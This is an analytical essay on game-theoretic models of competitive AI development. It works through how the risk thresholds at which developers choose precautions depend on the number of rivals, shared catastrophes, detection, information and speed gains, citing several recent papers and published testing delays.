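A second assumption has the opposite effect: the table only lets a developer be careful throughout, be fast throughout, or copy its rival. In a race of 100 rounds against a rival that is always careful, a developer could skip precautions in two rounds and finish one round early. Its risk of disaster would be about 2% of p, and it would win the whole prize instead of half. That is worth the risk to the developer at any value of p. If firms can skip a few precautions unnoticed, a risk above the best-reply threshold won't keep them fully careful, although it should still deter them from dropping precautions altogether.

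### More than two developers

Han and colleagues extend the race to N developers. In each round, a careful developer gets one share of the market's income and a fast one gets s shares, so if k developers are careful, the income is split into k + s(N − k) shares. Unless everyone is careful, the fast developers divide the prize equally. A conditionally safe developer stays careful only while every other developer does, so one fast developer is enough to make it go fast too.

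The collective threshold stays at 1 − 1/s. Each developer gets 1/N of the prize whether all N are careful or all are fast, so N cancels.

The selection threshold rises. In a group, risk dominance gives equal weight to every possible number of fast rivals, from none to N − 1. A careful developer gets a share of the prize in only one of these N cases, when all its rivals are careful too, and that share is 1/N. A fast developer always gets a share: all of the prize if it is the only fast one, half if there are two, and so on down to 1/N. These shares add up to

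H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N

Careful development is therefore selected when 1/N > (1 − p) × s × H_N, or

**p > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s)**

For two developers, H_N is 1.5 and the formula reduces to 1 − 1/(3s). The best-reply threshold, again calculated from the same payoffs, is 1 − 1/(Ns), because a developer that breaks ranks now gets the whole prize instead of one Nth. With s = 1.5:

| Developers | Collective threshold | Best-reply threshold | Selection threshold |
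|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

With five developers, the dilemma zone runs from 33% to 94%, so competition produces careful development only if the risk from skipping precautions is above 94%. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer who goes fast, and one is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones.

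Most of the increase in the selection threshold comes from the first few rivals. Going from two developers to five adds 16 percentage points, while going from five to ten adds fewer than four. Merging ten firms into five would therefore do little for safety in this model. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a UChicago News article, describes an economic model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn that also links competition to a preference for speed.

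### The long race

In a long race, the prize adds almost nothing to a developer's earnings per round because it is spread over so many rounds. Han and colleagues use a million rounds, so a prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per round. The risk level at which precaution pays then depends mainly on market income and the cost of safety.

Suppose first that there is no detection. Two careful developers earn b/2 − c each, and two fast ones earn (1 − p)b/2 each. The pair does better by being careful when **p > 2c/b**, which is 0.5 with b = 4 and c = 1. The speed factor drops out because the developers split the market evenly whether both are fast or both are careful, so the pair gains only the cost of precautions by going fast.

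Competition between developers that are always careful and developers that are always fast still depends on speed, since a fast developer takes a larger share of the market from a careful one. Risk dominance requires

(b/2 − c) + (b/(s + 1) − c) > (1 − p) × [sb/(s + 1) + b/2]

which gives

p > [4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1)]/[b(1 + 3s)]

or 0.64 in the example. Without detection, then, unconditional safety faces an ordinary dilemma between 0.50 and 0.64, with developers going fast when they would all be better off careful.

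Conditional safety does much better. It loses a little in the first round, copies its fast rival from then on, and earns b/2 in nearly every round of a very long race. The condition becomes

(b/2 − c) + b/2 > (1 − p) × (b/2 + b/2)

or **p > c/b**, which is 0.25. This is half the collective threshold. Between 0.25 and 0.5, competition selects conditionally safe developers, who are careful with each other, although the pair would earn more by going fast. At a risk of 40%, two careful developers earn 1.0 each per round and two fast ones would earn 1.2.

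The figure of 0.25 depends on a questionable entry in the payoff table. A conditionally safe developer with a fast rival skips precautions in every round but the first, so it should face nearly the full risk of disaster. But its payoff in the table has no factor of 1 − p, which amounts to assuming no risk. With that factor included, the left side of the condition becomes (b/2 − c) + (1 − p)b/2, and the threshold rises from c/b (0.25) to 2c/b (0.5). This equals the collective threshold, so the two no longer conflict.

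One reading of the rules makes the original entry correct. Cimpeanu and colleagues tie the disaster to the precautions the winner has omitted, and a conditionally safe developer always loses narrowly to a fast one. This reading makes some sense if the danger lies in the finished technology. It is harder to defend in a long race, because both developers sell products made without precautions for almost the whole time, yet only one of them can have an accident.

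Extra developers raise the collective threshold in a long race, unlike in a short one. Without detection, the threshold becomes Nc/b, because each developer pays for its own precautions but shares a market that doesn't grow with the number of developers. With b = 4 and c = 1, it is 0.75 for three developers and 1 for four, where careful developers only break even. The same arithmetic applies to the game that Pham and colleagues gave to language models, in which b is 4 for every group size, so five careful developers each lose 0.2 per round and can make money only from the prize. Han and colleagues set b to 6 in their long-race examples with more than two developers, which would give each of five careful developers a profit of 0.2 per round.

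### Detection in a long race

Detection matters in a long race because it takes away market income, and there is little else to lose. The collective threshold for two developers becomes

p > 1 − (b − 2c)/[b(1 − d²)]

For larger groups, Han and colleagues assume for simplicity that all fast developers are caught together or not at all. This replaces 1 − d² with 1 − d, and 2c with Nc.

The next table uses b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5 for two developers. Its last column keeps the published payoff for conditional safety. With the correction, that column would equal the collective threshold.

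| Detection probability d | Collective threshold | Always careful selected above | Conditional safety selected above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |

Detection lowers every threshold, but it lowers the unconditional-safety threshold much faster than the collective one. When d is above about 0.18, careful development is selected at levels of risk where the pair would earn more by going fast. This result doesn't depend on conditional safety, so the correction doesn't change it.

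With d = 0.5 and a risk of 20%, the payoffs are:

| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| **Fast** | 0.96 | 1.20 |

A developer does better by being careful whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both were fast than if both were careful. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which being careful is defecting and being fast is cooperating. Each developer has a strong reason to be careful because a fast developer that is caught loses customers, and most of what it loses goes to its rival. But two fast developers together lose the market's income only when both are caught in the same round, which happens a quarter of the time.

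### Should a regulator ever encourage risk-taking?

Han and colleagues conclude from results like these that a regulator should sometimes promote risk-taking in a long race. The abstract of the journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, repeats the claim, and Cimpeanu and colleagues restate it as a need to support unsafe innovation when the risk is low. Han's later summary is less clear. It says that risk-taking in long races "should be regulated for society's benefit", which on its own could easily be read as advice to discourage risk-taking.

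The argument is valid if the aim is to raise developers' average earnings. In the example, both would gain 0.2 per round if they both stopped taking precautions. But the model's measure of welfare leaves out everyone else. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge a similar limit in their experiment, which studies risks to the developer, although many real safety failures harm other people.

It doesn't take much harm to outsiders to reverse the advice to encourage risk-taking. Each fast developer gains 0.2 per round and has a 20% chance of a disaster. The expected harm therefore exceeds the gain if a disaster harms outsiders by more than 1 unit for every round of the race, which is what a single careful developer would earn in the same time. A faulty recommendation system might well do less harm than that, but a disaster involving anything capable of killing people would almost certainly do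 more.

The long-race calculation does not support the usual defence of risk-taking, that users benefit from faster progress, though they may. Going fast never raises the market's total payout above b in a round, and the prize is too far away to affect the result. In the example, each fast developer saves 1 per round on precautions but loses 0.5 through detection and 0.3 through the risk of disaster, for a net gain of 0.2. In this part of the model, the gain from what Han and colleagues call speedy innovation comes from saving on safety. Testing whether users gain from speed would require a model that includes them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) proposes models of that kind, with users and regulators as participants alongside the companies.

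The same objection applies less strongly to the innovation zone of a short race, because developers there do gain from reaching the prize sooner.

### Averages per round or totals for the whole race?

Reaching the prize sooner is a benefit in itself because the model divides all payoffs by the number of rounds. Two fast developers share the same B as two careful ones, but after W/s rounds instead of W, so their average share per round is s times as high.

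If developers care about the total they take home, the s disappears. Two careful developers then get B/2 each. Two fast ones get (1 − p)B/2, and a fast developer with a careful rival gets (1 − p)B. The thresholds for a short race become:

| | Average per round | With s = 1.5 | Total for the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective** | 1 − 1/s | 0.33 | 0 |
| **Best reply** | 1 − 1/(2s) | 0.67 | 1/2 |
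| **Selection** | 1 − 1/(3s) | 0.78 | 2/3 |

The innovation zone disappears because, when speed only decides who gets the prize, developers as a group gain nothing by hurrying, and any risk gives them a reason to want precautions. The warning that a rule might destroy value in a short race therefore depends on the decision to average. The dilemma remains without averaging, since competition still selects fast development at every risk up to two thirds.

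Fernández Domingos and Han use totals in their version of the game. The game ends at a hidden time that doesn't depend on how fast anyone goes, after nine rounds on average, and whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100. If a developer can only be always careful or always fast, these numbers give a collective threshold of 0.13, a best-reply threshold of 0.51 and a selection threshold of 0.66. These are close to the values for totals, and the small difference comes from the market income and the cost of precautions.

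Averaging per round suits a developer that can start another race of equal value as soon as it finishes one, such as a studio that makes one game after another. Totals suit a prize that comes only once and is worth the same whenever it arrives. (They are a poor fit for the long race, where the market income stops when somebody finishes, so that fast developers cut short their own earnings.)

Suppose the prize is worth F times as much if everyone goes fast and it arrives early. The short-race thresholds are then 1 − 1/F, 1 − 1/(2F) and 1 − 1/(3F). Averaging per round is equivalent to setting F to s, and using totals is equivalent to setting it to 1. For most prizes, F is probably somewhere between these two values.

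The lone developer's project in the previous section was worth 100 if careful and 115 if fast, so F is 1.15. If two developers race for that project, the collective threshold is 0.13, the best-reply threshold 0.57 and the selection threshold 0.71. The collective threshold equals the lone developer's break-even risk when delay is the only drawback of precautions and there is no liability, because 1 − 1/1.15 equals 15/115. A single owner would take such precautions at any risk above 13%, but in the race, competition favours precautions only when the risk is above 71%, more than five times as high.

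## Adjusting the thresholds when a disaster harms everyone or rivals are unequal

In the race calculations so far, a careful developer keeps its earnings when a fast rival has a disaster. That assumption fits a drug that poisons its buyers, but an engineered virus or an AI system that escapes human control could ruin careful developers along with everyone else. In such a *shared disaster*, a developer's precautions protect it only if it finishes first. If a less careful rival wins, the developer loses the prize and is also exposed to the rival's risk.

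*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies two states that could each build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Each state can pause, which removes the risk, or race, which brings a risk p of disaster if it wins. Pausing corresponds to careful development and racing to fast development.

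Suppose that the winner takes everything and that the two states are equally capable. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a disaster costs each state C, whichever of them caused it. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A state that races against a pausing rival wins with probability w. The expected payoffs for the state in the row are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
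|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 1/2 | 1 − w − wpC |
| **Race** | w(1 − p − pC) | (1 − p)/2 − pC |

In the top right entry, the pausing state wins with probability 1 − w. Its rival wins with probability w, and a share p of those wins end in a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by C.

Pausing is the better reply to a pausing rival when the top entry in the first column is the larger one, which gives

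**p > (1 − 1/(2w))/(1 + C)**

This is the best-reply threshold when disasters are shared. The second column gives the threshold against a racing rival:

**p > (w − 1/2)/(1/2 + C(1 − w))**

If a racer beats a pauser nine times out of ten (w = 0.9) and a disaster is ten times as bad as a win is good (C = 10), the risk threshold above which a state does best to pause is 4% if it expects its rival to pause and 27% if it expects its rival to race. At a risk of 10%, a state therefore does best to do what it expects its rival to do.

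The thresholds are so far apart because a pause removes much less risk when the rival is racing. A state racing against a pausing rival creates a 0.9p chance of disaster, which it can eliminate by pausing. Against a racing rival, pausing lowers the chance only from p to 0.9p, since the rival will probably win and may cause the disaster. If the cost fell only on the state that caused the disaster, the threshold against a racing rival would be (2w − 1)/(1 + C), or 0.07, while the threshold against a pausing rival would stay at 0.04.

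| w | C | Threshold against a pausing rival | Threshold against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.030 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.222 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.040 | 0.267 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.817 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.045 | 1 |

With w = 1 and C = 0, the first formula gives one half, which is the best-reply threshold found earlier for total earnings in a short race. The collective threshold is again zero.

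C can be very large. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project feared an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly would not have gone ahead if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With w = 0.9 and a pausing rival, that limit implies a C of roughly 150,000.

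### Four strategic situations

When rivals are equal, the two thresholds divide the range of risk into three parts. Below the lower threshold, racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above the higher one, pausing is always the best choice, which they call Safe Harmony. Between the two is Trust, where there is one equilibrium in which both states pause and another in which both race, so the result depends on what each state expects the other to do. The fourth situation, Subversion, arises only when rivals are unequal. The stronger state pauses, and the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake.

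The paper's appendix solves for the cost of a disaster at a given risk, rather than for the risk at a given cost. With equal rivals and a winner who takes everything, its formulas rearrange into the two thresholds above. (One intermediate line of the derivation contains a slip, but the final formula is correct.)

The appendix also ties w to the risk, p. A state that accepts more risk gains more speed, so w rises with p according to the formula w = 1/(1 + e^(−p/σ)), where σ stands for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. At the paper's risk of 15% and a σ of 0.1, w is 0.82. Two equal states are then in Preemption if C is below 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is above 8.9. Doubling σ makes the race more random, so accepting risk helps less and the boundaries drop to 0.8 and 2.2. If σ stays at 0.1 but the loser gets 30% of the value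 of winning, the boundaries drop to 0.8 and 5.9.

Because of this link between risk and speed, a higher risk can make pausing less worthwhile. With C = 10 and σ = 0.1, pausing is the best reply to a racer at a risk of 15% but not at 20%, because the extra speed that comes with the higher risk outweighs the extra danger. The threshold formulas are therefore safe to use only when the speed gained by skipping precautions stays the same as the risk changes. This assumption usually suits a regulator, which can estimate the speed gain separately but doesn't know the risk.

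Now give one state a lead of 0.2 on the paper's capability scale, where racing is worth 0.15. If both pause, the leader wins 88% of the time. Racing would raise that only to 97%, so the leader prefers to pause against a pausing rival even if C is zero. The laggard's chance would rise from 12% to 38%, which is much more tempting. The results for the two cases are:

| Cost of a disaster, C | Equal rivals | One rival ahead by 0.2 |
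|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A lead can therefore help or hurt. When C is 5, it removes the danger that both states race out of mutual suspicion, because the laggard knows the leader will pause whatever the laggard does. When C is 3, the lead rules out the mutual pause that equal rivals could have reached, and it is the weaker state that needs to be persuaded to pause.

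### Racing at an expected loss

Return to equal rivals with w = 0.9 and C = 10. At a risk of 15%, the payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −1.25 |
| **Race** | −0.59 | −1.08 |

If both states race, each expects to lose 1.08, so both would be better off if nobody built the technology. But a state that stopped alone would expect to lose more, 1.25, because its rival would still probably win and the danger would barely fall. When both race, each expects a loss at any risk above 1/(1 + 2C), which is 4.8% here, but neither has a reason to stop alone until the risk reaches 27%.

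Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same pattern among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their model, a firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

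A race with these payoffs is very hard to stop, but a regulator who acts before it begins can prevent it much more easily. A state that gives its rival an even chance of pausing or racing expects −0.38 from pausing and −0.83 from racing. In general, pausing is risk-dominant when p is above (2w − 1)/(w + 1/2 + C), which gives a selection threshold of only 0.07 here. At a risk of 15%, it is therefore sensible for a state to pause if it knows nothing about its rival, but to race if it sees its rival already racing.

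Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the extreme case, in which the rival is certain to deploy if the first developer waits. Suppose that deploying a technology costs 10, that it works safely with probability 0.8, and that a disaster costs each side 1,000. A developer that deploys first expects 0.8 times the prize, minus 200 for the risk of disaster, minus 10. If it waits, it gets no prize but still expects to lose 200 from the risk of disaster. The expected disaster loss is the same either way, so deploying first is better whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5. But deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 262.5.

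Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". If the disaster costs 2,000 instead, the upper limit rises to 512.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5. A larger disaster therefore widens the range in which developers go ahead at an expected loss, without deterring anyone. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back from a first strike avoids the war, so a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to attack.

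The cancellation corresponds to w = 1 in the formula for a racing rival, where C drops out and the threshold is 1. It is exact only if waiting has no chance of helping. With w = 0.99 and C = 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.05, because a 1% chance of winning safely matters a lot when the alternative is so bad. Tan's result is consistent with the finding by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, that restraint is stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. They consider states that haven't started racing, so the threshold against a pausing rival applies.

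A developer has even more reason to deploy first if it thinks its own technology is safer than its rival's. Suppose the first developer believes its technology would be safe with probability 0.81 and its rival's with probability 0.80. It then expects deploying first to reduce the expected loss from a disaster by 10. That covers the cost of deployment, so it would go ahead even if the prize were worth nothing. In Tan's model, the developers who worry most about a disaster and trust their rivals least therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

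### When a disaster destroys only what developers have earned

Han and colleagues test a milder form of shared harm in their own race model. When a fast developer has a disaster, its careful rival loses a fraction γ of what it has earned. If γ is 0, only the fast developer loses its earnings, and if γ is 1, both developers lose everything they have earned.

In a short race, the collective and selection thresholds don't change. A careful developer with a fast rival has already lost the prize, so it can lose only its small market income in a disaster. The best-reply threshold doesn't change either, because it assumes the rival is careful.

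Fast development becomes more common in a long race, where income matters more. In the earlier long-race example without detection, raising γ from 0 to 1 moves the selection threshold from 0.64 to 0.74 for developers who are always careful, and from 0.25 to 0.50 for conditional safety. The second shift is the same as in the corrected long-race calculation because both changes multiply the same payoff by 1 − p.

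The extension can't represent a disaster in which developers lose more than they have earned from the race. A careful company might also lose its other products, its staff or the country it operates in. Those losses belong in C, and they are why Roussel and colleagues get thresholds of a few per cent while Han and colleagues get 67% or 78%.

### Choosing how fast to go

Real developers can choose how cautious to be, not just whether to race or stop, and several models allow for this. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know nobody's capability, each team's level of precaution is μ/(en), where μ is the range of capabilities, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. At this level, the gain from a small cut in precautions, x, equals the loss. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ, and each extra win is worth e times the team's level of precaution. But the team would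 have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of disaster of x. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) therefore take full precautions only if differences in capability count for at least twice as much as the whole range of precautions.

In that model, a disaster is never worse for a team than a bitter enemy winning, so the model has no equivalent of a large C. The teams also choose only once.

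*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of a firm's top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster arrives and permanently ends their profits. The firms can race at top speed or *pace*, advancing only as fast as safety research does. The term comes from a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow AI development until safety research catches up.

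A firm's profits grow at a rate α when it advances at top speed and shrink at a rate β when its rival does. If the hazard is the same at any distance beyond the safe level, the results are:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

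Suppose that α is 0.4 a year, β is 0.2 and safety research moves at half of top speed. When both firms pace, each gives up growth of 0.2 from its own progress but gets back 0.1 because its rival also slows down. Pacing together is therefore worthwhile if it avoids a hazard of more than 10% a year. A leader that paces while its rival keeps racing gives up the full 0.2, so pacing alone is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard of more than 20% a year. As with the two thresholds of Roussel and colleagues, the cut-offs differ because caution is worth more when the rival is also cautious.

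Faster safety research favours pacing because firms then have less to gain by running ahead of it. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows as firms get further beyond the safe level. But if capability is already far beyond that level, waiting for safety research to catch up takes so long and is so dangerous that firms keep racing, even under the strategy that would otherwise have led them to pace.

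*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much racing and coordination might differ. In its model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower takeoff means more safety knowledge by the time AI reaches each level of capability.

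A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by a large enough amount, which Gan calls the hurdle. For a common rule that binds all the laboratories, the hurdle is the monthly discount rate, r. For a laboratory in a race it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning. The first term is N times r because each laboratory counts only its share of the danger it creates. The second term is the value of taking the prize from rivals. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

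Racing laboratories get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the laboratories, the takeoff takes 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 6%.

However, the 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on research, and sets κ so that this is their best choice. Only the figures for the common rule are results. If racing instead carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a benefit of 21 percentage points rather than 69. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ can reproduce the assumed behaviour. If waiting added nothing to safety knowledge, a slower takeoff would only prolong the danger, and laboratories would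 not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

The table compares the switch points in these models.

| Model | What developers choose | When they are careful | What makes them more careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Level of precaution | μ is at least en | Skill matters more, less enmity |
| Roussel and colleagues | Pause or race | Risk is above the best-reply thresholds | Costlier disaster, smaller advantage for the winner |
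| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed, at every moment | Hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β) or (1 − g)α | Faster safety research, more patience |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Split between speed and safety | No single switch, but racing has negative value above a critical market size | Fewer firms |
| Gan | Share of computing power for research | A month of delay cuts the hazard by more than the hurdle | Lead matters less for the prize, fewer laboratories |

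In all five models, competition can push developers to a speed that none of them would choose for the group, but the effect of softening the competition differs between models. In the models by Armstrong, Roussel and Gan, developers are more careful when they lose less by coming second. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a lower β makes racing together more profitable for both firms, so they pace only at a higher hazard.

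The Harris School article and Gan also differ on how much one developer can achieve alone. According to the article, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too. By Gan's numbers, if one of the three laboratories adopts the coordinated pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. By the same logic, an agreement that audits safety without limiting speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, would leave Gan's hurdle unchanged.

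### Seeing a rival's progress

Knowledge about rivals makes a race more dangerous in one of these models and safer in another. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, both then take full precautions and there is no risk. The probability of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the three probabilities are 0%, 33% and 42%, so knowing both capabilities is more dangerous in this case than knowing only one's own.

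When capabilities are public, the leading team's level of precaution equals its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its level of precaution is 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would have an incentive to cut its own precautions and overtake it.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder. In an extension of their model, a firm sees its rival's new technology only after a delay, when the rival deploys it. A firm that abandons pacing can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers used above, a discount rate of 25% a year and a hazard of 12% a year, their formula implies that pacing holds only if the delay is shorter than about 17 months. At a hazard of 11%, the limit is about eight months. Below 10%, pacing fails however short the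 delay, and above 20% it holds for any delay.

The two results conflict because competitors use information differently in each model. In the older model, teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to what a rival does later, so they can use information only to judge when cutting corners is likely to win the race. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching each other, so they can respond to a breach, and the prospect of a response discourages breaches. An inspector who publishes a snapshot of who is ahead may therefore do harm, while one who monitors progress continuously could help, provided that firms can adjust their speed in time.

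Gan considers an even more open arrangement, in which every laboratory publishes its findings on capability at once. No laboratory can then get ahead, because each one's research advances them all, so they slow to the coordinated pace without a rule. Gan points out that in practice laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Adding rivals

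Thresholds rise with the number of developers when the risk is private, and they also do so in most of the shared-disaster models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. In Gan's calculation, two racing laboratories take 28 months with a 53% probability of catastrophe, three take 18 months with 75%, and four take just under 15 months with 81%.

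The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives an exception. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. If capability matters a great deal (μ = 10, e = 1), the probability of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

Polborn's model gives a more general exception, in which each player decides how loosely to restrict its version of a technology. A looser version is stronger in the competition that follows, but if the loosest one exceeds an unknown limit, everybody suffers a catastrophe. Nobody gains from being stricter than the loosest rival, because that sacrifices strength without making anyone safer. All the players therefore end up equally loose, at a level determined by the player who values winning most.

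With more players, a slight increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins, so the incentive to loosen restrictions is weaker. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that two is the most dangerous number of players whenever the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the value of the prize. With C = 10, the incentive to loosen restrictions is about a third weaker with five players than with two.

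In Polborn's model, another developer adds no danger unless it is more eager to win than anyone already in the race. The same unknown limit applies to all developers, and they all end up as lax about safety as the most reckless one. A regulator who persuades only the cautious developers to be stricter would therefore achieve nothing. If each developer instead runs a separate risk of an accident, more developers mean more accidents, and Gan finds that total risk still rises with the number of laboratories in the cases calculated, from one to five.

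### Unequal connections

Developers can also differ in how many rivals they have. Cimpeanu and colleagues keep the private disasters of Han and colleagues' race but place the developers on a network, where each one competes with and copies only its neighbours. On a grid where every developer has the same number of neighbours, either four or eight, the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones hardly change.

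The results differ on scale-free networks, where most developers have a few connections and a handful of hubs have very many. In a short race, these networks make careful development common at risk levels where it would otherwise be rare, which shrinks the dilemma zone but doesn't eliminate it. The effect is stronger when a developer's neighbours also compete with each other. In a long race, the same networks mostly help developers reach the best outcome for the group, but they sometimes spread fast development at risk levels where the group would do better by being careful.

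The hubs, which are the best-connected developers, strongly influence everyone else. Cimpeanu and colleagues made some developers permanently careful, starting with the hubs. In short races within the dilemma zone, this led much of the population to take precautions. When the risk was so low that the group would rather go fast, a few careful hubs slowed the others much less. In long races, making one developer in a thousand permanently careful, at the largest hub, was enough in most runs to make everyone careful, including in cases where the developers would have earned more by going fast.

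The effect of the best-connected firms, or hubs, depends on how the model measures success. A developer's score is the sum of its earnings from all its races, so a hub earns a high score partly by competing more often, and its neighbours then copy whatever it does. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each score by the number of races, the results were almost the same as on the grid. Supervising only the hubs is therefore a reasonable plan only if small firms imitate the biggest firm rather than whichever earns the most per product.

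## Estimating the speed gain, the cost of safety and the prize

Researchers chose the inputs behind the published race thresholds rather than measuring them. Han and colleagues turned to theory partly because data on the AI race are hard to get, and Cimpeanu and colleagues tried speed factors from 1 to 5. A regulator who wants thresholds for a real technology needs empirical estimates, and should start with the inputs that affect the thresholds most.

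This table applies the short-race formulas to three speed factors:

| Speed factor s | Collective threshold | Selection, 2 developers | Selection, 5 developers | Selection, 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Raising the speed factor from 1.2 to 3 adds 50 percentage points to the collective threshold, but only 17 to the selection threshold for two developers. The selection threshold depends more on the number of rivals.

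Rivals are fairly easy to count. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the provider's own service. The speed factor is much harder to observe, so estimating it deserves most of the effort. The safety cost matters only in a long race. In a short race, the share of the prize that a latecomer gets matters more than the prize's size.

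### The speed gain

If precautions add D months to a project that would otherwise take T months, the speed factor s is (T + D)/T. The collective threshold, 1 − 1/s, is then D/(T + D), the share of a careful developer's schedule spent on precautions. For example, if safety work takes up three months of a twelve-month schedule, the threshold is 0.25.

At AI companies, D has ranged from days to months. OpenAI's testers had up to six months with GPT-4 but only days with the later o3, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report on which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* is based. People involved described the newer tests as less thorough, although a shorter test isn't necessarily worse, since software can replace manual work. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* adds that GPT-4's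 dangerous capabilities were discovered two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would probably have missed them.

Anthropic has supplied three more figures. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company held back its Mythos model for four months in 2026. In November it postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones.

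| Precaution | Length | s if the rest takes 12 months | s if the rest takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of o3 | Days (here 7) | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for research | 14 days | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 6 weeks | 1.12 | 1.23 |
| Holding back Mythos | 4 months | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Testing of GPT-4 | Up to 6 months | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The 12 and 6 months are assumptions, and they matter about as much as the measured delays.

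Some of these speed factors are probably too high, because a company keeps working during a delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches essay about Anthropic's announcement, points out that the company released new models in September and again in November. The delay held up only one training run. Testers also find ordinary faults that the developer would have had to fix anyway.

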